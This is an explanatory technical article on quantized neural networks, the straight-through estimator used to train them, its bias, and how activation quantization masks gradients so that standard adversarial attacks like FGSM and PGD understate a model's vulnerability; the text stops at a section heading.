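# Straight-through estimators in quantized neural networks: their bias, and whether they hide vulnerability to attack

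## What is a quantized network, and why does backpropagation fail on it?

A quantized neural network holds some of its numbers at low precision. An ordinary network uses 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers for its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, and its activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. Quantization rounds the weights, or both the weights and the activations, to a small set of levels: 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits, and two at 1 bit. Engineers quantize networks to fit them onto phones and consumer graphics cards and to run them faster.

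The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, but the standard methods for training a network, and for finding inputs that fool it, rely on derivatives. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but largely ignores it when computing derivatives. The resulting derivative differs from the true one, which raises the questions of why training with it works at all and whether it makes quantized networks look safer from attack than they are.

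### The quantizer

A quantizer is a function that maps a real number to the nearest of a finite set of levels. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, a guide from the chip company Qualcomm, describe the most common type, the uniform quantizer, whose levels lie at equal distances from one another. In its symmetric form it divides by a step size, rounds, clips and rescales:

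$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{clamp}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the step size, the distance between neighbouring levels, and the clamp replaces any integer outside the range with the nearer endpoint. The bit width $b$ sets the range, which for signed integers runs from $q_{\min} = -2^{b-1}$ to $q_{\max} = 2^{b-1}-1$. A more general version adds an integer offset, called the zero-point, which shifts the grid to suit values that lie mostly on one side of zero.

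With 4 bits and a step size of 0.1, the integers run from −8 to 7, so the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2.34 after division, 2 after rounding and 0.2 after rescaling, with a rounding error of 0.034. A weight of 1.3 becomes 13 after division, is clamped to 7 and comes out as 0.7, with a clipping error of 0.6. Rounding errors never exceed half a step, so a smaller step lowers that limit, but it also shortens the range and clips more values. The choice of $s$ is therefore a compromise between the two errors.

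A one-bit quantizer has only two levels. The usual choice is the sign function, which returns +1 for $x \geq 0$ and −1 otherwise. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) applied it to both the weights and the activations. Such networks, called binarized neural networks (BNNs), are the extreme case of quantization.

### What rounding saves, and where the quantizers sit

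Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for the stored numbers by a factor of 4 and the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, by the reckoning of Nagel and colleagues. The larger saving depends on rounding both sides of the multiplication. If a layer's weights are $s_w W^{\mathrm{int}}$ and its inputs are $s_x x^{\mathrm{int}}$, the two step sizes move outside the sum,

$$\sum_m \hat{W}_{nm}\,\hat{x}_m = s_w s_x \sum_m W^{\mathrm{int}}_{nm}\, x^{\mathrm{int}}_m ,$$

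and the hardware has only integers to multiply. In a BNN each stored weight takes one bit in place of 32, and cheap bitwise operations replace most of the arithmetic.

Many deployed networks use weight-only quantization, which rounds the weights to, say, 4 bits for storage and converts them back to 16-bit numbers before each multiplication. Full quantization also rounds the activations. In the standard notation, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

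The choice depends on what limits speed. When a language model serves one user, it must read every weight from memory for each token it generates, so smaller weights mean faster output. Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't*, collected public timings and found that 4-bit weights made one 14-billion-parameter model 2.12 times faster at a batch size of one and cut its memory use from about 28 to 10 GB. The speedup was only 1.02 times for a different model serving 256 sequences at once. At that batch size arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the arithmetic still runs at 16 bits. Rounding the activations too lets the multiplications run on low-precision circuits, which is why *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) associates W4A4 with large batches and processing long prompts. The distinction matters even more for attacks than for speed, because only full quantization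 puts a quantizer between the network's input and its output.

A second choice is when to quantize. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model. Quantization-aware training (QAT) runs the quantizer inside the network during all or the last part of training, so that the weights can adapt to the rounding. PTQ needs little or no data and usually suffices at 8 bits. *StableQAT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that PTQ's accuracy falls sharply below 4 bits. QAT is then worth the extra training. According to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, about 5,000 steps of QAT on the open Gemma 3 models reduced the rise in perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, caused by 4-bit rounding by 54%. The 4-bit weights of the 27-billion-parameter version take up 14.1 GB, down from 54 GB. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a format for phones, with some parts at 2 bits, that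 shrinks the smallest Gemma 4 model to 1 GB.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training computes how the loss, a number that measures the output's error, would change with each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, under which the derivative of a composed function is the product of the derivatives of its parts. It starts from the loss and works backward through the layers, multiplying by the derivative of each operation it passes.

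The graph of the 4-bit quantizer from the example above, with $x$ on the horizontal axis and $\hat{x}$ on the vertical, is a staircase of sixteen steps. The jumps come halfway between levels, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. On each step, a small change in $x$ leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged, so the derivative is zero. At a jump, the derivative is undefined. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives these zero and undefined derivatives as the reason plain backpropagation cannot train a quantized network. A real-valued weight hardly ever lands exactly on a jump, so in practice the quantizer contributes a factor of zero to the gradient.

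Suppose a network multiplies an input of 3 by a single rounded weight, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The full-precision weight is 0.234, which rounds to 0.2, so the output is 0.6 and the loss is 0.16. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rounded weight is $2 \times (0.6 - 1) \times 3 = -2.4$, which means that increasing the rounded weight would reduce the loss. But the chain rule multiplies −2.4 by the slope of the rounding function at 0.234, which is zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weight. Increasing the full-precision weight by just 0.02 would move it past the rounding threshold at 0.25, so it would round to 0.3 and the loss would fall to 0.01.

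The zero gradient is the correct slope of a loss that is flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, so better software would not fix it. A quantizer's zero derivative makes the whole product zero, whatever the other factors are. In a network with several routes from a weight to the loss, backpropagation adds up one product per route, and the sum is zero if every route passes through a quantizer. An unrounded shortcut around a quantizer would let part of the gradient through.

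### Two gradients

Write the loss as $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct label. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, and holds the data fixed. An attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, to learn how to change an image so that the loss rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both into one expression:

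$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst change $\delta$ within a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. The outer minimization trains a network to withstand that change.

Quantization can block the training gradient, the input gradient, or both. During QAT, the software keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, called the latent weight, and rounds it for each forward pass. The loss depends on the latent weight only through this rounding, so the training gradient is zero even if the network rounds only its weights. After training, the rounded weights are constants, and multiplying the input by 0.2 or 0.3 is as differentiable as multiplying it by 0.234. A network that rounds only its weights is therefore as differentiable in its input as a full-precision one.

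Rounding the activations changes this, because the signal from the input then passes through a staircase function in every layer. Courbariaux and colleagues feed the image into the first layer of their BNN without binarizing it, but a sign function follows that layer, and the exact gradient with respect to anything before a sign function is zero. PTQ avoids the training problem because it rounds only after training, but a model fully quantized with PTQ has the same zero input gradient as one that went through QAT.

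### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognize it. Research has concentrated on images, where pixel values are close to continuous and gradient methods apply directly. The attacker must keep the perturbation $\delta$ within a limit, usually the max-norm limit $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, which allows each pixel to change by at most $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the limit.

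Most attacks push up the same loss that training pushes down. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $u_1, \dots, u_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which is small when the correct class has a high probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiply all three logits by ten and the ranking stays the same, but the top probability rises to 0.99995. The size of the logits thus affects the loss and its gradient even where it has no effect on the predicted class.

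Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step, moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

They argue that such a small change can have a large effect because networks behave almost linearly and have many inputs. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the attack can shift the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shift is 3.9, though each pixel contributes very little. On MNIST, the standard set of such digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 raised the error rate of a shallow softmax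 classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. For a photograph classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues showed an example with $\epsilon = 0.007$, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

FGSM's virtue is speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design does not aim at the best possible perturbation, and notes that many small steps give better results than a single large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this iterative kind:

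$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Each step has size $\alpha$ and uses a fresh gradient at the current image $x^t$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. Even their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept only 46% robust accuracy against PGD after training against it.

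All this assumes an attacker who can compute $\nabla_x L$. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a white-box attack, one with full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Score-based attacks use the output probabilities or logits, often to estimate a gradient by slightly changing the input and recording the change in the score. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on the target. None of these attacks needs the target's derivatives. An estimated gradient can even reflect a jump in a staircase function, if the change to the input is large enough to cross a threshold.

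White-box attacks that use exact gradients fail on a fully quantized network. The gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero, and FGSM returns the original image. PGD stays at its starting point. If that point was chosen at random within the limit, the attack only adds random noise. Such noise often has essentially no effect because its expected contribution to any weighted sum is zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out when they discuss adding it to training images. The network's robust accuracy, measured with these attacks, would therefore be close to its ordinary accuracy even if there were adversarial examples nearby.

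This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trace severe masking to the quantization of activations. Later accounts don't always separate rounded weights from rounded activations. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), for example, warns that the zero derivative of rounding creates a false sense of security about "heavily quantized" networks. The warning is sound for networks that round their activations, but a language model in the W4A16 format rounds only its weights, so its input gradient is intact.

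## How does the straight-through estimator work?

The straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the quantizer in the forward pass, when the network computes its output, but replaces the quantizer's derivative in the backward pass, usually with 1. In the earlier example of a single weight at 0.234, the STE multiplies the gradient at the rounded value, −2.4, by 1 instead of 0. Gradient descent then applies this gradient to the full-precision weight, which increases the weight.

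### Origin: units that output a random 0 or 1

The method predates its use in quantized networks and goes back to an online course that Geoffrey Hinton taught in 2012. The slides, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, describe a network that compresses a document into 30 binary digits and reconstructs it from them. The original procedure added noise to the inputs of the 30 units during training, which drove their outputs toward 0 or 1, and applied a threshold only after training. The slides credit Alex Krizhevsky with an easier way, in which each unit outputs a random 0 or 1 during training, with a probability that depends on its input. The backward pass proceeds as if the unit had output the probability itself, which changes smoothly with the input.

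Bengio (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons*, described Hinton's idea in a slightly different form: backpropagate through a hard threshold as if it were the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Later that year Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named this the straight-through estimator and tested it. Their stochastic binary neuron computes a weighted sum $a$ of its inputs, turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, and outputs a random bit $h$:

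$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They tried two substitutes for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$:

$$g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \qquad \text{or} \qquad g = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\; p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the derivative of the sigmoid. Including it makes the backward pass treat the unit as if it had output $p$, as in Hinton's course, while omitting it treats the whole path from $a$ to $h$ as the identity. The factor never exceeds 0.25 and is 0.09 for a unit that fires with probability 0.1, so including it weakens the gradient most for units that are almost always on or off. Bengio and colleagues got better results without it.

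Bengio and colleagues wanted to skip computation, not to store numbers in fewer bits. In their test network for the MNIST digits, each of 2,000 hidden units had a gate that could switch it off, and a penalty during training kept each gate open about 10% of the time. A gate saves computation only when it outputs exactly zero, so a smooth gate would not work. The network with straight-through gates had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven they compared. The best baseline, with ordinary non-random gates, had 1.60%. The difference is 21 of the 10,000 test images, so although the experiment is good evidence that the method can train a network, it is weak evidence that the method beats the alternatives. Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased.

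*DoReFa-Net* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2016) defines an STE more broadly, as an operator whose forward and backward operations can be chosen independently. For a random bit $q$ that equals 1 with probability $p$, the paper justifies copying the gradient from $q$ to $p$ on the grounds that $q$ equals $p$ on average. Ordinary rounding isn't random, so this argument doesn't apply, and the only justification is that the rounded value stays within half a quantization step of the original.

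### The training loop

Quantization-aware training applies the straight-through rule to every weight at every step. Here $w$ is a full-precision latent weight, $\hat{w}$ is its rounded value and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

1. Round the latent weight: $\hat{w} = Q(w)$.
2. Run the network forward with $\hat{w}$ and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to find $\partial L/\partial \hat{w}$, the gradient with respect to the rounded weight.
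4. Copy that gradient to the latent weight, as if $\partial \hat{w}/\partial w$ were 1.
5. Update the latent weight: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \partial L/\partial \hat{w}$.
6. Return to step 1 with the next batch of data.

After training, the rounded weights are the finished model and the latent weights can be discarded. *PARQ* (2025) points out that this loop differs from ordinary gradient descent only in that it evaluates the gradient at the rounded weight but adds the update to the latent one. Evaluating the gradient at the latent weight would turn the procedure back into full-precision training. The loop's arithmetic also usually runs in floating point. Song and colleagues describe the standard practice, called fake quantization, in which the software rounds a number to the nearest level but stores the result as a floating-point value.

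Suppose the levels are the multiples of 0.5, so the threshold between 0.5 and 1.0 is 0.75. The latent weight starts at 0.62, the input is 1 and the target is 1.0. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The weight rounds to 0.5, so the output is 0.5, and the gradient with respect to the rounded weight is $0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$. Each update therefore adds 0.05 to the latent weight.

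| Latent weight | Rounded weight | Loss | Copied gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

For two updates nothing visible happens: the output and the loss stay the same while the latent weight climbs. The third update carries it over the threshold, the loss drops to zero and the weight stops moving. With the true gradient, which is zero at 0.62, the weight would stay at 0.62 and the loss at 0.125 forever. (With a target of 0.8, which is not one of the levels, the copied gradient would never reach zero and the weight would end up hopping back and forth across 0.75.)

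The example also shows why the loop needs latent weights. If the software stored only the rounded weight, the first update would take it from 0.5 to 0.55, the next rounding would return it to 0.5, and the same would happen with every later update. Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) make this argument in *BinaryConnect* for weights of −1 and +1. Gradient descent adds up many tiny, noisy changes, so the latent weights that accumulate them must have high precision, even if the weights that the network computes with do not.

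### One line of code

Automatic differentiation software computes gradients without being told about latent weights or copying. Programmers can get the STE from it with a single expression:

$$\hat{x} = x + \mathrm{stop\_gradient}\left(Q(x) - x\right)$$

The stop-gradient operator returns its argument unchanged in the forward pass and has a gradient of zero in the backward pass. It is `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow and `detach` in PyTorch (*Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass*, 2021). In the forward pass, $x$ and $-x$ cancel and leave $Q(x)$. In the backward pass, the bracket counts as a constant, so only the first $x$ contributes, with a derivative of 1. For the weight above, the forward pass computes $0.62 + (0.5 - 0.62) = 0.5$, and backpropagation differentiates $x - 0.12$, which has slope 1 and equals the correct output, 0.5, at $x = 0.62$.

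The same line works with any smooth function $s(x)$ in place of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = s(x) + \mathrm{stop\_gradient}\left(Q(x) - s(x)\right)$$

The output is still $Q(x)$, but the gradient is now that of $s$. With the sigmoid as $s$, this is the 2013 variant that keeps the sigmoid's derivative. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this form to simulate chemical reactions. The forward pass picks one reaction at random, exactly as a standard simulation would, and the backward pass differentiates through a smooth version of the choice. *LayerRoute* (2026) applies it to gates that skip whole layers of a language model, a setting close to the original one. Skipping layers saves computation only after training, because the gradient for each gate depends on what its layer would have output, so during training every layer must run even when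 its gate is closed.

Programmers can instead write the backward rule by hand, since PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow all let them attach a custom gradient to a function. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (2026) implements the identity rule this way in all three.

Where the programmer puts the substitution can change the gradient. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) warns about products of two functions. Suppose both functions output exactly zero for negative inputs. By the product rule, the gradient of the product is the sum of each function's slope times the other's value. If each function has its own STE, the slopes come from smooth versions of the functions but the values are still the hard zeros, so the gradient is zero for negative inputs. A single STE around the whole product avoids this problem because the backward pass takes both slopes and values from the smooth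 versions.

### Passing the gradient only within range

The identity is a poor stand-in for a quantizer outside its range. The sign function returns +1 for an input of 0.1 and also for an input of 5. A small decrease would flip the output in the first case, while the second would take a decrease of more than 5, yet a slope of 1 everywhere sends both inputs the same gradient. Courbariaux and colleagues therefore let the gradient through in their binarized networks only where the input $r$ to the sign function lies between −1 and 1. With $q = \mathrm{sign}(r)$,

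$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} \cdot \mathbf{1}_{|r| \leq 1},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They found that performance was significantly worse without it.

*Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) derives this clipped form from random rounding. Suppose the output is +1 with probability $(r+1)/2$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, and −1 otherwise. An input of 0.4 then gives +1 with probability 0.7, so the average output is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The average equals $r$ between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, a shape known as the hard tanh. The clipped STE uses the slope of this average in place of the zero slope of the rounding function, although the network itself rounds deterministically.

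Quantizers with more levels use the same idea. The software treats the rounding as the identity but differentiates the clamp correctly, so the slope is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. On the 4-bit grid from −0.8 to 0.7, a weight of 0.234 receives its gradient and a weight of 1.3 receives none.

For an activation, the blocked gradient is temporary, since the next image may bring the value back into range. A latent weight outside the range could stay there permanently if only the loss gradient moves it. The usual precaution for binary weights is to clip the latent weight to the interval from −1 to 1 after every update, which keeps it in range. *BinaryConnect* gives another reason for clipping, which is that latent weights would otherwise grow very large without affecting the binary ones. With updates of 0.01 in the same direction, a latent weight of 10 would need about a thousand updates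 to change sign, while a latent weight of 1 would need about a hundred. The clipped rule is still used, for instance for the activations in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026).

### Weights, activations and the step size

The early methods differ mainly in which numbers they round. *BinaryConnect* rounds only the weights. Nothing else in the network is a staircase, so the gradient with respect to the rounded weights is exact, and the copying in step 4 is the only substitution. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic version had a test error of 9.90%, compared with 10.64% for the same network without binarization or any other regularizer (a technique against overfitting). Courbariaux, Bengio and David suggest that the rounding acts as noise, which often reduces overfitting. A version with random rounding reached 8.27%, but they tested it with its latent weights, so that figure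 does not describe a binary network.

Binarized networks also round the activations, so the clipped rule applies at every sign function between layers. Backpropagation must pass through all the later quantizers to reach an early layer, so the gradient with respect to that layer's rounded weights is no longer exact. Courbariaux and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 errors of 10.15% and 11.40% in two implementations, somewhat above the 9.90% for binary weights alone. Continuing backpropagation to the input image gives a nonzero gradient with respect to the image, which is what an attacker needs.

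Zhou and colleagues extended the method to any number of bits. Their basic quantizer takes a number between 0 and 1 and rounds it to one of $2^k$ evenly spaced levels:

$$r_o = \frac{1}{2^k-1}\,\mathrm{round}\left((2^k-1)\,r_i\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_o}$$

With two bits the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an input of 0.4 becomes 1/3. The backward rule has no range condition because other functions bring the numbers into range first. Weights of two or more bits pass through a tanh function and a rescaling, while activations pass through a bounded function. Backpropagation differentiates all of these functions normally. For one-bit weights, Zhou and colleagues multiply the sign of each weight by the average absolute value of the weights in the layer, and again treat this step as the identity in the backward pass.

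They also rounded the gradients to reduce the computation needed for training. To do this, they reversed the STE, using the identity as the forward operation and the quantizer as the backward operation. Gradients needed random rounding and more bits than weights or activations did. On photographs of house numbers, their largest network, with one-bit weights and activations, was 93.4% accurate with 2-bit gradients, 96.8% with 4-bit gradients and 97.1% with full-precision gradients. Without any quantization, the network reached 97.5%.

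In all of these methods, training adjusts the weights while the spacing of the levels follows a fixed rule. *Learned Step Size Quantization* (2019) trains the step size $s$ as well. It treats the rounding as the identity and differentiates everything else in $\hat{x} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/s)$ in the normal way. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial s} \approx \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) - \frac{x}{s}$$

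for values within range. A value clipped to the top or bottom level contributes the integer of that level, since $\hat{x}$ is then a fixed multiple of $s$.

For $x = 0.234$ and $s = 0.1$, the formula gives $2 - 2.34 = -0.34$, so a smaller step should raise the rounded value. The exact derivative is 2, with the opposite sign, because the rounded value is $2s$ as long as the integer stays at 2. But if the step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.093, $x/s$ passes 2.5, the integer jumps to 3 and the rounded value rises from 0.2 to 0.279. The exact derivative ignores such jumps. The straight-through formula partly accounts for them, because its size grows as $x$ nears a threshold, where a small change in the step is most likely to cause a jump. *Learned Step Size Quantization* presents this as its advantage over earlier ways of training the range, whose gradients ignored the distance to the threshold.

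### What the latent weights are

*Latent Weights Do Not Exist* (Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) argues against treating the latent weights of a binarized network as the real model and the rounded weights as a coarse copy. Only the sign of a latent weight affects the network's output. Its magnitude, which the paper calls inertia, determines how much contrary evidence it takes to flip the sign. On this view, a latent weight combines a binary weight with a running tally that belongs to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The table above shows such a tally in a less extreme quantizer, where the updates from 0.62 to 0.72 only brought the model closer to its next change.

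They tested the view that binary weights are a coarse copy of the latent weights by running trained networks with the latent weights instead, while keeping the activations binary. If the binary weights were only an approximation, accuracy should have risen. It consistently stayed about the same or fell, even after they recomputed the statistics that the network uses to normalize its activations. This result applies only to deterministic rounding, since they studied no other kind. The random version of BinaryConnect did perform well with its latent weights, which have a clear meaning there because each is the average of the binary values that the network draws. The argument is also weaker at higher precision, because at 8 bits a latent weight within range is so close to its rounded value that either set of weights could serve as the model.

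The tally view implies that multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and all the initial latent weights by the same positive number has no effect on the binary network. Every latent weight keeps its sign, so the first forward pass and its gradients are the same. The updates scale by the same number as the weights, so the signs also agree at every later step. Helwegen and colleagues prove this result for substitute gradients that don't depend on the magnitudes of the latent weights. Clipping breaks this condition, so the theorem rarely holds exactly in practice. But in one experiment a learning rate of 1 worked much better than 0.01, and shrinking the initial weights a hundredfold gave the lower rate the same improvement.

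They then built an optimizer, Bop, without latent weights. For each binary weight, Bop keeps a moving average $m$ of recent gradients,

$$m_t = (1-\gamma)\,m_{t-1} + \gamma\, g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the binary weight and $\gamma$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Bop flips the weight when $m$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in size and has the same sign as the weight, which means that the recent gradients have consistently favoured the opposite value. On CIFAR-10, Bop reached 91.3% accuracy, against 90.9% for a carefully tuned network with latent weights. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it was ahead by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on three architectures, though the figures for latent weights came from earlier publications and not from matched runs. *A Bop and Beyond* (2021) later added a second moving average to the method.

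With Bop, a binarized network can learn without a full-precision version of itself. Bop still needs a precise number per weight to accumulate gradients, and Helwegen and colleagues acknowledge that with a threshold of zero it is mathematically similar to training latent weights by gradient descent. It also doesn't replace the STE for activations. Bop uses the gradient with respect to the binary weights directly, but in a network with binary activations that gradient still has to pass through sign functions. Two of the three ImageNet networks used the STE there, and the third used a different surrogate.

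## In what sense is the estimator biased?

The bias of a gradient estimator is the difference between its expected value and the true gradient of the expected loss. Its variance is the spread of individual estimates around that expected value. Averaging over more samples reduces variance but does not change bias. The definition of bias requires something random to average over and a true gradient worth estimating. The random binary units for which Hinton proposed the STE have both. Ordinary rounding is not random and its true gradient is zero, so it is much less clear what "biased" means there.

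### A random binary unit

Write $b$ for the output of the random binary neuron described earlier, $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$ for the probability that it is 1, and $f(b)$ for the loss. The output jumps between two values, but the expected loss, $p f(1) + (1-p) f(0)$, changes smoothly with $a$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{d}{da}\,\mathbb{E}[f(b)] = p(1-p)\,\big[f(1) - f(0)\big].$$

The STE, in the form that keeps the sigmoid's derivative, draws one $b$ and returns $p(1-p)f'(b)$. Its expected value is

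$$p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[f'(b)] = p(1-p)\,\big[p f'(1) + (1-p) f'(0)\big].$$

The true gradient contains the difference in loss between the two outputs, and the STE replaces that difference with the slope of the loss. The slope equals the difference if $f$ is a straight line, which makes the STE exact on every sample, but they generally differ if $f$ is curved.

With $f(b) = (b - 0.45)^2$ and $p = 0.3$, the loss is 0.2025 at $b = 0$ and 0.3025 at $b = 1$. The true gradient is therefore $0.21 \times 0.1 = +0.021$, and gradient descent should lower $p$. The slope of $f$ is −0.9 at $b = 0$ and 1.1 at $b = 1$, which averages to $0.7 \times (-0.9) + 0.3 \times 1.1 = -0.30$, so the expected STE gradient is $0.21 \times (-0.30) = -0.063$. The bias is −0.084, which reverses the gradient's sign.

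Descent with the STE thus raises $p$. The average slope at any $p$ is $2(p - 0.45)$, so $p$ rises to 0.45 and stays there. Training therefore raises the expected loss from 0.2325 to 0.2475, while the best choice, $p = 0$, has an expected loss of 0.2025.

The expected loss splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b-0.45)^2\big] = (p - 0.45)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the loss of a unit that outputs $p$ itself, and the second is the variance of the random bit. For this loss, the expected STE gradient is exactly the derivative of the first term. The STE therefore trains the unit as if it could output 0.45, and leaves out the loss added by jumping between 0 and 1.

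In the example, the estimator has the wrong sign for a single unit. This contradicts Bengio and colleagues, who wrote that the estimator, though biased, "has the right sign" for a single layer of neurons. They preferred to drop the factor $p(1-p)$, but that factor is positive, so dropping it does not change the sign. Their claim does hold for one unit if the loss only rises or only falls between 0 and 1.

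The bias also depends on how the loss is defined between 0 and 1, even though the unit outputs only those two values. The formula $0.2025 + 0.1b$ gives the same losses at 0 and 1 as the squared error above, so the true gradient is the same. But because this formula is a straight line, the STE returns the correct +0.021 every time. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, point out that every function of binary variables has an equivalent of this kind, for which the STE is unbiased. Finding it is impractical for most networks, but for a squared error applied to a weighted sum of the units, it takes only a simple correction to the loss. They also repeat an example in which the STE has the wrong sign on every sample, not just on average. With $f(b) = b - \sin(2\pi b)$, the loss rises by 1 between outputs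 0 and 1, but its slope at both is $1 - 2\pi$, or about −5.3.

### An unbiased estimator and its cost

Bengio and colleagues also gave an estimator with no bias at all,

$$\hat{g} = (b - p)\, f(b),$$

which is a special case of REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The proof takes one line. The unit outputs 1 with probability $p$, in which case the estimate is $(1-p)f(1)$, and it outputs 0 with probability $1-p$, in which case the estimate is $-p f(0)$. The average is $p(1-p)[f(1) - f(0)]$, the true gradient. The estimator never uses the slope of $f$, so nothing depends on what the loss does between 0 and 1, and it needs no backpropagation through the rest of the network. It only raises the probability of outputs that happened to come with a low loss.

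The drawback of this estimator is noise. Adding 10 to the loss does not change which output is better, and the gradient remains 0.021, but in the example the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.12 to 4.7. Subtracting a constant from the loss removes this kind of noise without introducing bias, since $b - p$ averages to zero. Bengio and colleagues derived the constant that minimizes the variance. With a single unit, this constant removes the variance entirely. For the original loss it is 0.2725, and the estimate is then 0.021 whichever value the unit outputs.

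With many units, no constant reduces the variance enough. Suppose 1,000 other units of the same kind add their losses to the total. The estimator multiplies the first unit's $b - p$ by the whole loss, including random changes that the first unit did not cause. Even with the best constant, the standard deviation is 0.66, more than 30 times the gradient. Bringing the standard error down to the size of the gradient would take about 1,000 samples. The other units do not affect the STE here, because backpropagation gives each unit the slope of the loss with respect to its own output.

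In Bengio and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the unbiased unit needed a learning rate of 0.001 for the gating part of the network, a hundredth of the rate elsewhere. With it, test error was 1.89%, half a percentage point higher than with the STE. But *MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator that significantly outperformed the STE on certain tasks, and cited this as evidence that unbiased estimators are more reliable.

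### The estimator as a linear approximation

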